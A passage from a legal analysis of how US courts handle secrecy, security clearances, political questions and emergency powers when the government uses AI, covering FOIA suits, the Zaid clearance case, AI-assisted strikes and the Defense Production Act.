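Justice Samuel Alito, writing for the majority, rejected the idea that the government could tell a judge in private whether it had monitored the plaintiffs, because a terrorist could then find out whether he was under surveillance by filing a lawsuit and seeing whether the judge dismissed it. That is a good reason not to answer everyone who asks, but it also means that an innocent person gets no answer, even if the surveillance was unlawful.

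The plaintiffs in *Clapper* at least suspected that they were under surveillance. A job applicant whom a classified model rated as a security risk might get the same letter as every other rejected applicant and never think of suing.

### Asking for the records

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request federal records and sue if an agency refuses. The refusal counts as the injury, so *Clapper* doesn't block these suits. But Exemption 1 allows an agency to withhold properly classified records. Judges may read the records in private, though they usually accept a detailed sworn explanation from the agency. Exemption 3 covers information that other statutes protect, and a 1959 law protects almost all information about the NSA's activities.

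*ACLU v. NSA*, a case history that Choi, Weeks and Hibbard began in 2017, shows how these exemptions work together. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) wanted surveillance records. The trial judge found that the agencies had properly withheld documents under Exemptions 1 and 3, and under Exemption 5, which covers privileged legal advice. The Second Circuit agreed in 2019. The agencies did release some documents during the case.

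An agency can also refuse to say whether it has any records. Lawyers call this a Glomar response, after the *Hughes Glomar Explorer*, a ship the CIA used to try to raise a sunken Soviet submarine. After a cyberattack on Google in 2010, a privacy group asked the NSA for its communications with the company, and in 2012 the D.C. Circuit allowed the NSA to neither confirm nor deny having any. The agency could presumably give the same response about its dealings with an AI developer.

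The NSA gave this answer in 2023 to Jordan Lassiter, who had asked how the agency uses AI to analyse data and gather intelligence. Lassiter's *NSA for Records on the Use of AI Learning in Data Analysis* reproduces the correspondence. The answer is hard to defend because the NSA has called itself a leader in AI among US intelligence agencies. Under *Fitzgibbon v. CIA* (1990), an agency cannot withhold specific information that officials have already made public. The NSA's statement surely confirms that it has some records about AI, but it doesn't reveal what they contain.

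The ACLU sued the NSA again in April 2024, seeking studies, roadmaps and reports on its use of AI. In its *Complaint for Injunctive Relief* (2024), the ACLU objects that NSA officials had publicly praised the completion of such documents without releasing any. FedScoop's *ACLU seeks AI records from NSA, Defense Department in new lawsuit* reports that the group also wanted the agency's plans for the technology. Two ACLU lawyers, Rather and Toomey, wrote that outsiders knew little beyond a short list of uses, including processing foreign languages, looking for threats on computer networks and monitoring the NSA's own analysts.

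No court ruling appears to have followed. The ACLU (2024) lists the case as ongoing, and *Parties*, from the legal news service Mealey's, describes both sides filing status reports. One important document, the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *Joint Evaluation of the National Security Agency's Integration of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), is still listed as classified, but the office now offers a copy in some form in its public reading room. The lawsuit may or may not have caused the release.

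Secrecy is harder to justify at civilian agencies. Democracy Forward's *FOIA Lawsuit* describes a suit against the housing and state departments over their use of AI, including its use to propose repeals of housing rules. The housing department could hardly classify that work, but Democracy Forward says the department had not produced the records.

Leaks sometimes help force the release of records that the government has withheld from requesters. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, spent years seeking the government's secret interpretations of a surveillance law. ITPro's *Electronic Frontier Foundation forces NSA to reveal surveillance documents* quotes the group's view that the government's position became "untenable" only after Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked documents in 2013. But the journalist Adam Klasfeld reported that, after the same leaks, another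 judge accused the government of "dissembling" and still ruled in the agencies' favour.

### Clearances

Staff on a classified AI project need security clearances, and so does any outside lawyer who wants to read its files. Each person must also have a "need to know" the particular information, so an agency can withhold a file from an opposing lawyer who already has a Top Secret clearance.

Courts are reluctant to review clearance decisions. Thomas Egan lost his job at a naval base because the Navy denied him a clearance over his criminal record. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the board that hears federal employees' appeals could not examine the reasons for the denial. A clearance decision is a prediction about whether someone might betray secrets, and the Court thought outsiders could not sensibly second-guess it.

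*Lee v. Garland* extended this rule to constitutional claims. The FBI revoked Jason Lee's clearance after he failed three polygraph tests, then fired him from his job as an intelligence officer. Lee had admitted being a source for articles criticizing the FBI's polygraph practices. He said the FBI revoked his clearance because of his race, national origin and protected speech. Judge Katsas held that no court could hear these claims, at least while Congress had not restricted the President's power over clearances.

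The Seventh Circuit also applied *Egan* in April 2026, against a former Homeland Security employee who alleged retaliation. Bloomberg Law's *Former DHS Worker’s Appeal of Security Clearance Review Denied* (2026) reports that the judges called the rule a "nonjurisdictional limit". That label may matter in a few cases, because the government can usually lose a nonjurisdictional defence if it doesn't raise it in time.

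Mark Zaid, a lawyer who represents whistleblowers, has so far got around *Egan*. He advised the intelligence official whose complaint led to President Trump's first impeachment, and Trump publicly called him a "sleazeball". In March 2025 Trump issued a memorandum directing agencies to revoke Zaid's clearance in the "national interest", and they did so without assessing him individually. After that, he could not see even a whistleblower complaint he had helped a client file.

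Judge Amir Ali ruled for Zaid on 23 December 2025. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) accepts that judges cannot review an agency's assessment of whether someone is trustworthy, but holds that they can review the method. In this case, the agencies had made no assessment. Ali found that Zaid was likely to prove retaliation for protected speech, a denial of due process and interference with his clients' choice of lawyer. He barred the government from enforcing the memorandum against Zaid.

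The government appealed in January 2026, according to Petrillo, Vandergriff and Moore's case history *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President* (2025, since updated). The government argues that the order intrudes on the President's authority over classified information, as the Washington Examiner's *Judge overstepped by ordering Mark Zaid’s security clearance restored* (2026) explains. The D.C. Circuit heard the case on 14 May, the same day as an appeal over Trump's orders against four law firms. The firms' lawyer called the orders a "blunderbuss" that bypassed the usual 13-step analysis, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Law Firm Targeting Over Security Queried by Judges* (2026).

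In *DOJ Asserts Broad Power In BigLaw Executive Order Appeal*, Foretek (2026) reports that a government lawyer conceded that day that courts would have no power to intervene even if a President revoked a clearance because of the holder's race, or because the holder refused to pay a $1 million bribe. The Knight Institute, a free speech organization that supports Zaid, lists his case as awaiting a decision.

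Even if Zaid wins, the exception may be easy to avoid. The government said it would obey the order during the appeal but did not rule out revoking the clearance again for new reasons, according to Foretek's *DOJ To Appeal Reinstatement Of Clearance For Mark Zaid* (2026). If an engineer on the AI project criticized its safety tests, the agency could open an individual review and find some doubt about the engineer's discretion. Under the clearance rules, officials must resolve any doubt in favour of national security, so the agency could then revoke the engineer's clearance. *Lee* would probably block a lawsuit over the revocation, even if the criticism was the real reason for it.

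Just Security's *Deference Should Follow Expertise, Not Pretext* proposes that judges defer to real security judgments but not to punishments that officials disguise as security measures. The distinction is sensible but hard to apply to clearances, because revoking one can be both a disguised punishment and a decision about access to secrets. The article treats Zaid's case as disguised punishment, yet it would also have *Egan* control decisions about access.

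Congress could settle the matter by giving courts a standard to apply. The Steady State's *Judicial Constraint of President’s Security Clearance Authority Affirmed* notes that Congress has legislated on secrecy before, for nuclear information and the records of President Kennedy's assassination. A statute could let judges review whether clearance decisions at a government AI project were retaliatory.

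### Staff who speak

People who leave secret work must often still submit their writing for government review before they publish it. Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, published a book about the fall of Saigon without submitting it. The government did not argue in court that the book contained secrets, but the Supreme Court made him hand over his earnings from it because he had broken his agreement (*Snepp v. United States*, 1980). Five former officials later challenged the review system as vague and slow, but the Fourth Circuit upheld it in *Edgar v. Haines* (2021).

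An engineer who wanted to give the hacked company a sworn statement about the laboratory would probably also need approval, possibly from the agency the company was suing.

Staff who reveal secrets without permission risk prison. The Espionage Act makes it a crime to give national defence information to someone not entitled to receive it, punishable by up to 10 years in prison per count. Courts have refused to let defendants argue that the disclosure served the public. Daniel Hale, a former Air Force intelligence analyst, gave a reporter documents about drone strikes and received a 45-month sentence in 2021. Someone who leaked the error rate of an AI targeting system would be subject to the same law. Staff can more safely report to inspectors general and congressional committees through official whistleblower channels, but those channels don't allow them to give secrets to a plaintiff's lawyer.

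Judges set some limits on how the government looks for leakers. In November 2026 a federal appeals court blocked a search of journalists' LinkedIn records because it would have exposed many sources unconnected to the investigation, according to Political Wire's *Appeals Court Hands Trump Setback in Leak Probe* (2026).

### Could the government classify AI research itself?

A government AI project could classify much of its own research under the ordinary rules. The executive order exempts basic science with no clear relation to national security, but methods for training hacking agents would hardly qualify. The ordinary rules don't generally cover research that universities and companies do independently, but Congress has extended secrecy controls to private information in two existing laws.

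| Law | Whose information it covers | When secrecy begins | AI research it could reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 13526 (2009) | The government's | When an official classifies it | Work in or for a government project |
| Atomic Energy Act (1946, rewritten in 1954) | Anyone's | As soon as the information exists | Only work that reveals nuclear weapons data or similar secrets |
| Invention Secrecy Act (1951) | Patent applicants' | When the patent office issues an order | Only methods that someone tries to patent |

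Under the Invention Secrecy Act, the patent office can order an inventor to keep an invention secret if a defence agency thinks publication would harm national security. In 1978 it imposed such an order on George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin who had designed an encryption device, and withdrew it after protests. AI developers could mostly avoid this law by keeping their methods as trade secrets or by publishing them without seeking a patent.

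The Atomic Energy Act's "born secret" rule is much broader. A physicist who works out a new bomb design at home has created secret information, even if no official knows about it. An AI model that produced a workable design might also create secret information.

In 1979 the government tested this rule in court against *The Progressive*, a Wisconsin magazine that planned to print an article by Howard Morland explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no clearance and said he had relied on public sources and interviews. Judge Robert Warren doubted that the article was a do-it-yourself guide. He stopped publication anyway, because the article might help another country build the bomb sooner and wrongly allowing it could contribute to nuclear war. While the magazine was appealing, a newspaper in Madison printed a letter with much of the same information. The government then dropped the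 case, and the article appeared that November. The appeals court never decided whether the rule was constitutional.

*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) supports a similar law for AI. It argues that the First Amendment protects academic research and probably commercial research too, though perhaps less strongly. If officials could classify this work, they could block its publication. Courts would consider that a classic prior restraint, a ban on speech before it is published, and would presume it unconstitutional. The government would have to prove that publication posed a "direct, immediate, and irreparable" threat to public safety.

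The test comes from a concurring opinion in the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, in which the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing a secret history of the Vietnam War. Mark and Scher expect courts to be more lenient towards a licensing system for releasing AI models, because it would give developers procedural safeguards. They also think the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights.

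The weakest premise in their case for classification is that a judge can be persuaded that misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend, meets the test. A paper about a training method harms nobody until someone reads it, obtains the computing power, trains a model and then misuses it or loses control of it. That chain looks a lot like the five guesses in *Clapper*. Supporters can reply that it may be too late to keep the method secret once the danger is immediate. The government would have a stronger case over instructions for breaking into a particular power grid than over a general improvement in training.

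The Atomic Energy Act does not help much here. It shows that Congress can pass such a law, but *The Progressive* did not settle whether the law would survive an appeal, even when applied to the hydrogen bomb.

A born-secret law for AI could also hinder lawsuits against the government. The hacked company can now show its server logs to anyone, because they are its own records. If information about advanced hacking agents were secret from the moment it existed, the company's investigation might produce a report that its lawyers could not legally read.

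### What would give the citizen standing

The citizen who suspects that the project's models read private messages needs more than suspicion to sue, and a leak can help only if it connects the citizen to the programme. In 2013 Snowden leaked a secret court order that required one Verizon division to hand over all its customers' call records. The ACLU was a customer of that division, and the government confirmed that the order was real. In *ACLU v. Clapper* (2015), the Second Circuit found that the ACLU had standing and that the call-records programme was unlawful.

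The Second Circuit also rejected the argument that nobody is injured until an analyst looks at the records. The NSA's computers searched the ACLU's records with every query, and the court considered that a sufficient injury. This reasoning would help plaintiffs challenge an AI system that reads millions of messages and shows very few of them to a person.

The same leak helped other plaintiffs less. In *Obama v. Klayman* (2015), the D.C. Circuit lifted an order against the programme because the plaintiffs were customers of Verizon Wireless, a different part of the company, and had not shown that the NSA was collecting their records.

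Plaintiffs may be unable to use even a document that names them. In 2004 the Treasury accidentally gave lawyers for Al-Haramain, an Islamic charity, a Top Secret document that they said proved the NSA had monitored them. The Ninth Circuit ruled in 2007 that the state secrets privilege barred them from using the document or their memories of it. They rebuilt the case from officials' public statements, and a trial judge awarded them damages in 2010. The Ninth Circuit threw out the award in 2012 because Congress had not waived sovereign immunity for their claim.

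An official admission is safer evidence than a leak because the government cannot easily deny it. But the admission would have to describe a group to which the citizen clearly belongs, such as everyone whose messages cross a named company's network. A statement that the NSA uses AI to study foreign communications would be too general. Even a specific admission may only get the citizen past standing. Wikimedia got that far and then lost to the state secrets privilege.

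A legal duty to notify people would help most. The majority in *Clapper* pointed out that the government must give notice before it uses intercepted communications against someone in court. At the time, however, prosecutors did not notify defendants when surveillance had led to the evidence only indirectly. They began to do so later in 2013. Agron Hasbajrami, a defendant who received notice, persuaded a federal judge in Brooklyn in 2024 that some warrantless searches of his intercepted communications had violated the Fourth Amendment. The judge nevertheless refused to exclude the evidence. Citizens get no notice if the government never uses such evidence against them in court.

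Congress already requires broader notice for ordinary criminal wiretaps. The court must normally notify the people named in a wiretap order within 90 days after the order ends, but can postpone the notice for good cause. A similar law could require notice whenever an AI system flags an American's messages and an official acts on the result. Allowing delays would partly address Alito's worry about alerting terrorists, though some foreign intelligence investigations last for decades.

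The content of the notice would matter, because the citizen wants an order to stop the surveillance. In *City of Los Angeles v. Lyons* (1983), a man whom police had choked could not get an order against chokeholds, because he could not show that they were likely to choke him again. A citizen told only that the surveillance had ended could fail for the same reason. The notice should therefore disclose whether the agency still keeps the messages and still uses its models to search them.

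## Political questions and deference: refusing to decide, or deciding lightly

The relatives of people killed in an AI-assisted strike can easily prove an injury, unlike a citizen who only suspects surveillance. But a judge may refuse to decide whether the strike was lawful.

When judges apply the political question doctrine, they dismiss the case without deciding whether the government broke the law. Judges who defer do decide, but they give extra weight to the government's view of the facts or the danger.

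The government usually wins whether a court refuses to decide or defers to the executive, but deference leaves the plaintiff a chance. In 2025 and 2026 the Trump administration argued in several cases that courts could not review the President's decisions at all. Most judges disagreed, and some then ruled against the President despite deferring to him.

### Six signs of a political question

By 1962 Tennessee had not redrawn its legislative districts for 60 years, and city voters complained that their votes counted for less than rural ones. In *Baker v. Carr* (1962), the Supreme Court held that judges could hear the complaint. It also listed six signs of a political question:

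1. The Constitution's text gives the issue to another branch.
2. Judges have no workable legal standard for resolving it.
3. Deciding it would first require a policy choice that judges should not make.
4. A ruling would show a lack of respect for another branch.
5. There is an unusual need to stand by a political decision already made.
6. Different branches might embarrass the country by giving different answers.

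Any one of the six signs can be enough. The Congressional Research Service's *The Political Question Doctrine* notes that four justices later said the list probably runs from most to least important. In *Zivotofsky v. Clinton* (2012), the majority mentioned only the first two. Lower courts still recite all six, but a government that relies only on the last four now has a weak argument.

The *Zivotofsky* case concerned a law that let Americans born in Jerusalem have Israel listed as their birthplace on their passports. The State Department refused to do this for a boy named Menachem Zivotofsky, because presidents had avoided saying who owned the city. Lower courts called his claim a political question. The Supreme Court disagreed, because he was asking whether the statute gave him a right and whether it was constitutional. Those are ordinary questions for a court, and judges could answer them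 without deciding who owned Jerusalem. In 2015 the Court decided the constitutional question against him, holding that Congress could not intrude on the President's power to recognize foreign governments.

The most relevant precedent for AI laboratories is *Gilligan v. Morgan* (1973). After Ohio National Guard troops killed four students at Kent State University, other students asked a federal judge to supervise the Guard's training and weapons. The Supreme Court refused to allow this because the Constitution leaves military training to the elected branches. California could expect the same result if it asked a judge to oversee testing at a military AI laboratory. The hacked company is in a better position because it wants compensation for one past event. A year after *Gilligan*, the Court allowed families of the dead students to pursue damages claims against Ohio officials.

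### The factory in Sudan

Lower courts apply the doctrine more readily, especially to military strikes. In August 1998, thirteen days after al-Qaeda bombed two US embassies in East Africa, President Bill Clinton ordered a missile strike on a factory in Sudan. Officials linked the factory to Osama bin Laden and to nerve gas. Its owners said it had nothing to do with either and made more than half of the medicines used in Sudan.

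The owners sued for $50 million in the Court of Federal Claims and lost. They then sued in a federal district court, which ruled that sovereign immunity barred their claims. On appeal they dropped their claims for money and asked only for a declaration that international law required the United States to pay them, and for a retraction of statements linking the factory's main owner to bin Laden.

In the D.C. Circuit's *El-Shifa Pharmaceutical Industries Company v. United States of America* (2010), all nine judges ruled against the owners of a factory that the United States had attacked, and five of the judges relied on the political question doctrine. That majority said courts cannot decide whether a strike was wise but can decide "purely legal issues" such as whether the government had authority to act. It held that both of the owners' claims would require a judge to decide whether the strike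 was justified. The owners had suggested a narrower question, whether officials would have attacked if they had known the truth about the factory, but the majority considered that a political judgment too. It added that it was not approving the strike.

The other four judges would have dismissed the case because no law gave the owners a right to sue. Judge Douglas Ginsburg accused the majority of inventing a "political decision doctrine", under which courts leave a plain legal question unanswered if the answer might reflect badly on a presidential decision.

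Judge Brett Kavanaugh objected that the Supreme Court had never applied the political question doctrine to a claim that the executive broke a statute. He argued that if a judge won't enforce a law that limits the President, the President wins a constitutional dispute with Congress that no court has openly decided. Kavanaugh has been on the Supreme Court since 2018, so this view could one day become more influential. It might not help the victims of a strike, because he also thought a law letting people sue over short-term bombing in self-defence might be unconstitutional.

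### The imam and the policeman

Salem bin Ali Jaber, an imam, preached against al-Qaeda in a Yemeni village in August 2012. Five days later, three strangers came looking for him. He was afraid of them, so he brought a policeman, Waleed bin Ali Jaber, when he met them. Four missiles killed all five men.

The families alleged that a US drone had fired the missiles in a "signature strike", an attack on unidentified people whose metadata shows a suspicious pattern of behaviour. They said the strangers had earlier been alone in open country and that Yemeni forces could have stopped them at a checkpoint. A Yemeni official offered one relative $100,000 and said it came from the US government, but withdrew that claim when the relative asked him to put it in writing.

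In *Ahmed Salem bin Ali Jaber v. United States of America* (2017), the families asked for a declaration that the strike was unlawful, and the D.C. Circuit dismissed the case because *El-Shifa* required it to. The families had pointed to the executive's own published rules for drone strikes, which could have given judges a standard. The court replied that an administration can adopt rules for itself without giving judges the power to enforce them. A plaintiff who relies on the Pentagon's AI policies would probably get the same answer.

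Judge Janice Rogers Brown wrote that opinion and then a second one criticizing its consequences. She thought *El-Shifa* sensible for a rare, single strike, but "a wholly inadequate response" to a procedure that the government repeats hundreds or thousands of times. She asked who would check this power if judges would not. She found very little oversight within the executive and called congressional oversight "a joke". But she thought courts too slow to keep up with the technology, and urged Congress and the President to create clear rules and ways to enforce them.

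Brown's point applies even more strongly to AI targeting. When a model recommends targets, one decision about its training data or acceptable error rate affects every later strike. A judge could in theory review that decision once instead of reviewing each attack. But the decision still involves weighing civilian lives against military advantage, so a judge bound by *El-Shifa* would probably refuse to review it.

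### The school in Minab

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system from the software company Palantir, helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press accounts citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November.

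Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*, 2026). The public evidence therefore does not show whether AI caused the deaths.

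It might make no difference in a suit against the US government. The Federal Tort Claims Act's exceptions for combat and foreign injuries would block compensation. A court would probably also refuse to issue a declaration, even if the Pentagon admitted that it had mistaken a school for a military building, because *El-Shifa* treats the question of a mistaken strike as political. This is strange, because a judge could easily find out whether a building was a school. The D.C. Circuit answers that a judge has no authority to say what the military should have done if it had known.

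Relatives would therefore have to choose their question carefully. In the D.C. Circuit, the likely responses are:

| What the relatives ask | Likely response |
|---|---|
| Was the strike a mistake? | A political question |
| Was the model too unreliable to recommend targets? | Probably a political question, because it weighs errors against military gain |
| Did the President have legal authority to use force? | A legal question in principle, though courts often avoid it |
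| Did an officer approve the target, as a statute required? | A legal question |
| Did the officer consider the target carefully enough? | Uncertain |

Relatives who sued a contractor in Virginia might get further. In an earlier round of the Abu Ghraib case against CACI, the Fourth Circuit held in 2016 that courts can hear claims about a contractor's unlawful acts even if the military controlled the contractor. The D.C. Circuit rejected this approach because a judge would have to decide whether the conduct was lawful to determine whether the court could hear the case. That criticism is fair, but the Fourth Circuit's approach at least produces a ruling on legality.

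### A law requiring human approval

Suppose Congress barred the armed forces from attacking any target recommended by an AI system unless a named officer had approved it. If the records showed no approval, the relatives' claim would raise a legal question rather than a political one. *El-Shifa* itself accepts that courts can decide whether the executive disobeyed a statute, and *Zivotofsky* supports this.

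The claim would be harder to decide if an officer had approved 80 targets in an hour. The relatives would argue that nobody could have considered them properly. If the statute required "meaningful" approval, a judge would have to decide how long an officer should spend on each target during a battle, which is close to a military judgment. Congress could reduce this problem by requiring things a judge can check, such as a second officer's signature or satellite images less than a month old.

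Existing policy is a poor substitute. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The phrase is vague, and the directive is an internal rule of the kind the court refused to enforce in *bin Ali Jaber*.

Besides passing a clear statute, Congress would have to let the relatives sue, because the Administrative Procedure Act excludes military authority exercised in the field in wartime. The government would argue that the law unconstitutionally limits the President's power as commander in chief. Supporters would reply that the Constitution lets Congress make rules for the armed forces. The President might win that argument, as he did in the passport case, but a judge would have to rule on it openly.

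### Should judges stay out?

Defenders of the doctrine say that judges do not know enough about war, that a trial would expose secrets, and that voters should hold leaders responsible for military decisions.

The best reason for judges to be cautious about individual strikes is that they lack military expertise. No American statute specifies how much intelligence a commander needs before attacking, but courts elsewhere have found usable standards in the law of war. Israel's Supreme Court ruled in 2006 that suspected terrorists count as civilians, whom the army may attack only while they take a direct part in hostilities.

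Secrecy is a weaker reason, because the state secrets privilege already deals with it without barring courts from the whole subject. The argument about voters is already weak for classified programmes, and it is weaker still when the people killed are foreigners who cannot vote in American elections.

Critics also argue that history contradicts the doctrine's defenders. The constitutional scholar Stephen Vladeck argued in *The Demise of Merits-Based Adjudication in Post-9/11 National Security Litigation* (2016) that courts since 2001 have increasingly avoided ruling on whether security policies are lawful. Kavanaugh's opinion in *El-Shifa* lists 14 Supreme Court decisions, from 1804 to 2008, in sensitive cases about security or foreign policy. One is *Hamdan v. Rumsfeld* (2006), in which the Court held during the war on terror that President George W. Bush's military commissions at Guantánamo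 broke federal law.

The cases on Kavanaugh's list give relatives only limited help. They concern matters such as detention, trials, seized property and passports, and none overturned a decision to attack a particular target abroad. But they show that judges can enforce a statute during a war, which would support a claim under a law requiring human approval.

The list also includes *Korematsu v. United States* (1944), which upheld the wartime exclusion of Japanese Americans from the West Coast. The Congressional Research Service recounts a warning from the constitutional theorist Alexander Bickel that a court can make a bad policy more durable by approving it. On that view, refusing to decide is better than ruling deferentially for the government. But a refusal would not have freed anyone in 1944, and it would have left no precedent for later generations to attack. The Supreme Court repudiated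 *Korematsu* in 2018.

Richard Fallon's *Political Questions and the Ultra Vires Conundrum* (2020) examines a puzzle in the doctrine, which is that a court can hardly say a decision belongs to the President without some view of how far the President's power extends. If so, a judge who refused to second-guess an AI-assisted strike would still have to answer a legal question, by deciding that choosing targets falls within the President's powers, and could say what lies outside them.

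### The Alien Enemies Act

The Alien Enemies Act of 1798 allows the President to detain and remove citizens of a hostile country, but only during a declared war or an "invasion or predatory incursion" by a foreign nation or government. In March 2025 President Trump proclaimed that Tren de Aragua, a Venezuelan gang, was invading the United States together with Venezuela's government. Officials flew Venezuelan migrants to a prison in El Salvador the next day.

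The Supreme Court ruled in April 2025 that detainees could not challenge their removal in a single nationwide suit. They had to file habeas petitions, which ask a judge to review a detention, in the district where the government held them. That made the cases harder to bring, but the Court also required the government to give detainees notice and let judges review how it interpreted the Act. Kavanaugh wrote that all nine justices agreed judicial review was available. Later that month the Court issued an order after midnight to stop removals from northern Texas.

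In September 2025 a panel of the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, ruled against the proclamation. Kudrin and Thomas (2025), in *Fifth Circuit Grants Preliminary Injunction Against AEA Tren de Aragua Removals*, explain that the facts the government put forward did not amount to war, invasion or predatory incursion. Judge Andrew Oldham dissented, calling the ruling "contrary to more than 200 years of precedent" (Associated Press, *Appeals court rules Trump cannot use Alien Enemies Act to deport members*).

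The full court vacated that decision but never ruled on the proclamation. In *W.M.M. v. Trump* (2026), the Fifth Circuit dismissed the appeal on 13 August because the government had already removed all three detainees under ordinary immigration law. No order could now help them, so the case was moot.

Judge James Ho agreed but would also have upheld the proclamation. He wrote that "judges may not review the President's determination of an invasion". He argued that everyone accepts that courts cannot question Congress's decision to declare war, and that the Act treats a presidential proclamation of invasion the same way. He relied on *Ludecke v. Watkins* (1948), in which the Supreme Court let the government remove a German three years after the fighting ended, because judges could not assess whether enemy aliens were still dangerous.

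Ho's comparison isn't convincing. A judge can look up a declaration of war because it is a formal act, but an invasion is an event, and the Act does not define an invasion as anything the President calls one. A judge can accept the President's account of what a gang did and still decide, as the panel had, that the word "invasion" does not cover it.

Vladeck, in *The End of the Alien Enemies*, considers the litigation a practical defeat for the administration. By every public indication, it has removed nobody under the Alien Enemies Act since 15 March 2025. But he points out that no binding precedent declares the proclamation unlawful, so this President or a later one could try again. The government avoided a lasting defeat even though it did not persuade the courts that the question was political.

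A government AI project could try the same tactic. If a judge seemed likely to rule that a laboratory had illegally copied the hacked company's files, the agency could delete them and ask for dismissal. The company would cite *FBI v. Fikre* (2024). In that case, the government took a man off the no-fly list and said his suit was over, but the Supreme Court let it continue because the government had not shown that it would never put him back. The laboratory would have to show that it would not take the files again.

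### The National Guard

In June 2025 Trump took control of California's National Guard and sent troops to Los Angeles after protests against immigration raids. The relevant statute, 10 U.S.C. § 12406, allows this during an invasion or rebellion, or when the President is "unable with the regular forces" to enforce federal law. The government argued that judges could not review his decision.

The Ninth Circuit (2025) rejected that argument but still sided with the government. It held that review must be "highly deferential" and that the President would probably win. It relied on precedents going back to *Martin v. Mott* (1827). In that case, a militiaman had ignored a call-up in the War of 1812, and the Supreme Court refused to let him dispute whether the emergency was real.

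Trump did worse in Illinois, where he wanted troops for Chicago. On 23 December 2025 the Supreme Court held 6–3 that he probably lacked authority, according to Just Security's *Trump v. Illinois*. The case depended on the meaning of "regular forces". The government said the term meant civilian law enforcement, but the Court said in an unsigned ruling that it "likely refers to the regular forces of the United States military", as Bloomberg Government's *Conservative Justices Split on Denying Trump Guard Deployment* (2025) reports. The President would therefore have to show why the Army could not do the job, and the government had identified no law allowing the military to do it in Illinois.

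Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Justice Clarence Thomas, would have given great deference to the President's assessment, according to Talking Points Memo's *Supreme Court Blocks Trump’s National Guard Occupation of Chicago*. But the President's knowledge of conditions in Chicago had little bearing on what Congress meant by "regular forces". A plaintiff challenging a government AI project should likewise look for a dispute about what a statute's words mean, rather than one about how dangerous the situation was.

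The California case came back to the Ninth Circuit, which ruled on 23 October 2026 that the Los Angeles deployment was probably illegal too. Somin (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Rules Trump Illegally Federalized National Guard in Los Angeles*, reports that the court gave the President only limited deference and read "rebellion" narrowly. The troops had left months earlier, so the ruling changed little in practice. The government had previously won in the same court over the same deployment, and the second ruling was possible only because the judges had rejected the political question argument in 2025.

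The government's remaining cases may be stronger. The Supreme Court has agreed to review a separate proclamation that declares an invasion and restricts asylum at the border, according to Law360's *Justices Will Review If Trump Can Bypass Asylum At Border*. Kavanaugh warned that the Illinois ruling might lead the President to use regular troops instead of the Guard. He could do so under the Insurrection Act, part of which applies "whenever the President considers" that unlawful obstruction makes it impracticable to enforce federal law through the courts. Braver (2026) argues in *Deference, the Insurrection Act, and the Statutory History* that judges must study the Act's history before deciding whether to defer.

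That wording matters for any future AI statute. If Congress let the President seize a model that "poses a grave danger", a developer could argue in court that its model posed no such danger. If the law applied "whenever the President considers" a model dangerous, the developer might have to show that the President did not believe the model was dangerous.

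## Emergency powers to take or direct private AI

No law in force in early December 2026 gives the President a general power to seize an AI model that he considers dangerous. A President who wanted to take over a developer would have to rely on older laws about defence production, foreign threats or exports, or claim the power directly from the Constitution. The older laws make it fairly easy to pressure a developer but quite hard to take its models.

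### What the Defense Production Act allows

Congress passed the Defense Production Act (DPA) in 1950 so that the armed forces could replace equipment quickly during the Korean War. Schadlow notes in *Rebooting the Defense Production Act* that the government has since used the act in hundreds of ways, some with little connection to defence. The original act also allowed the President to requisition property, but Congress let that power expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. Spencer Ackerman's proposal to confiscate the AI companies under the act therefore relies on a power that the act no longer contains.

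The strongest remaining powers are in section 101. The President can require any company he finds capable of the work to accept a contract that he "deems necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense", and to put that contract ahead of its other work. The government pays for what it orders. Anyone who wilfully disobeys faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both.

The same section lets the President allocate "materials, services, and facilities". He could use this power to reserve computing capacity in a commercial data centre for the military, even if the owner had promised that capacity to someone else. Section 101 requires the President to make two findings only when he controls a material's general distribution in the civilian market, so an order for one military customer probably needs neither. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization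 Act of 2026* (2026) explains that he must find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defence, and that the government cannot otherwise get it without seriously disrupting the civilian market.

Section 708 of the Defense Production Act lets competitors make voluntary agreements on defence problems and gives them a defence against antitrust claims. In June 2026 the Pentagon was using this power to let munitions suppliers "essentially collude", according to an official quoted in Breaking Defense's *Pentagon aims to sidestep potential ‘collusion’ through Defense Production Act* (2026). AI developers could perhaps use Section 708 to agree on common safeguards or a joint delay, but the government cannot force a company to join.

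The president can also use the act to make companies hand over information. President Joe Biden used it in 2023 to require reports on the training and safety testing of very powerful models. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

Most of the act was still in force in early December 2026 but was due to expire on 11 December. The Congressional Record on GovInfo contains the provision that moved the expiry date from 30 September, and GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* confirms that the bill became law. The act had lapsed for several weeks in late 2025. Sections 707 and 708, which cover liability and voluntary agreements, have no expiry date.

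A House bill would extend the act to 2031 and limit priority orders to natural disasters, public health emergencies and declared national emergencies. A committee approved it 41–0 in April. The President can declare a national emergency himself, which weakens the limit.

### The threats to Anthropic and Nvidia

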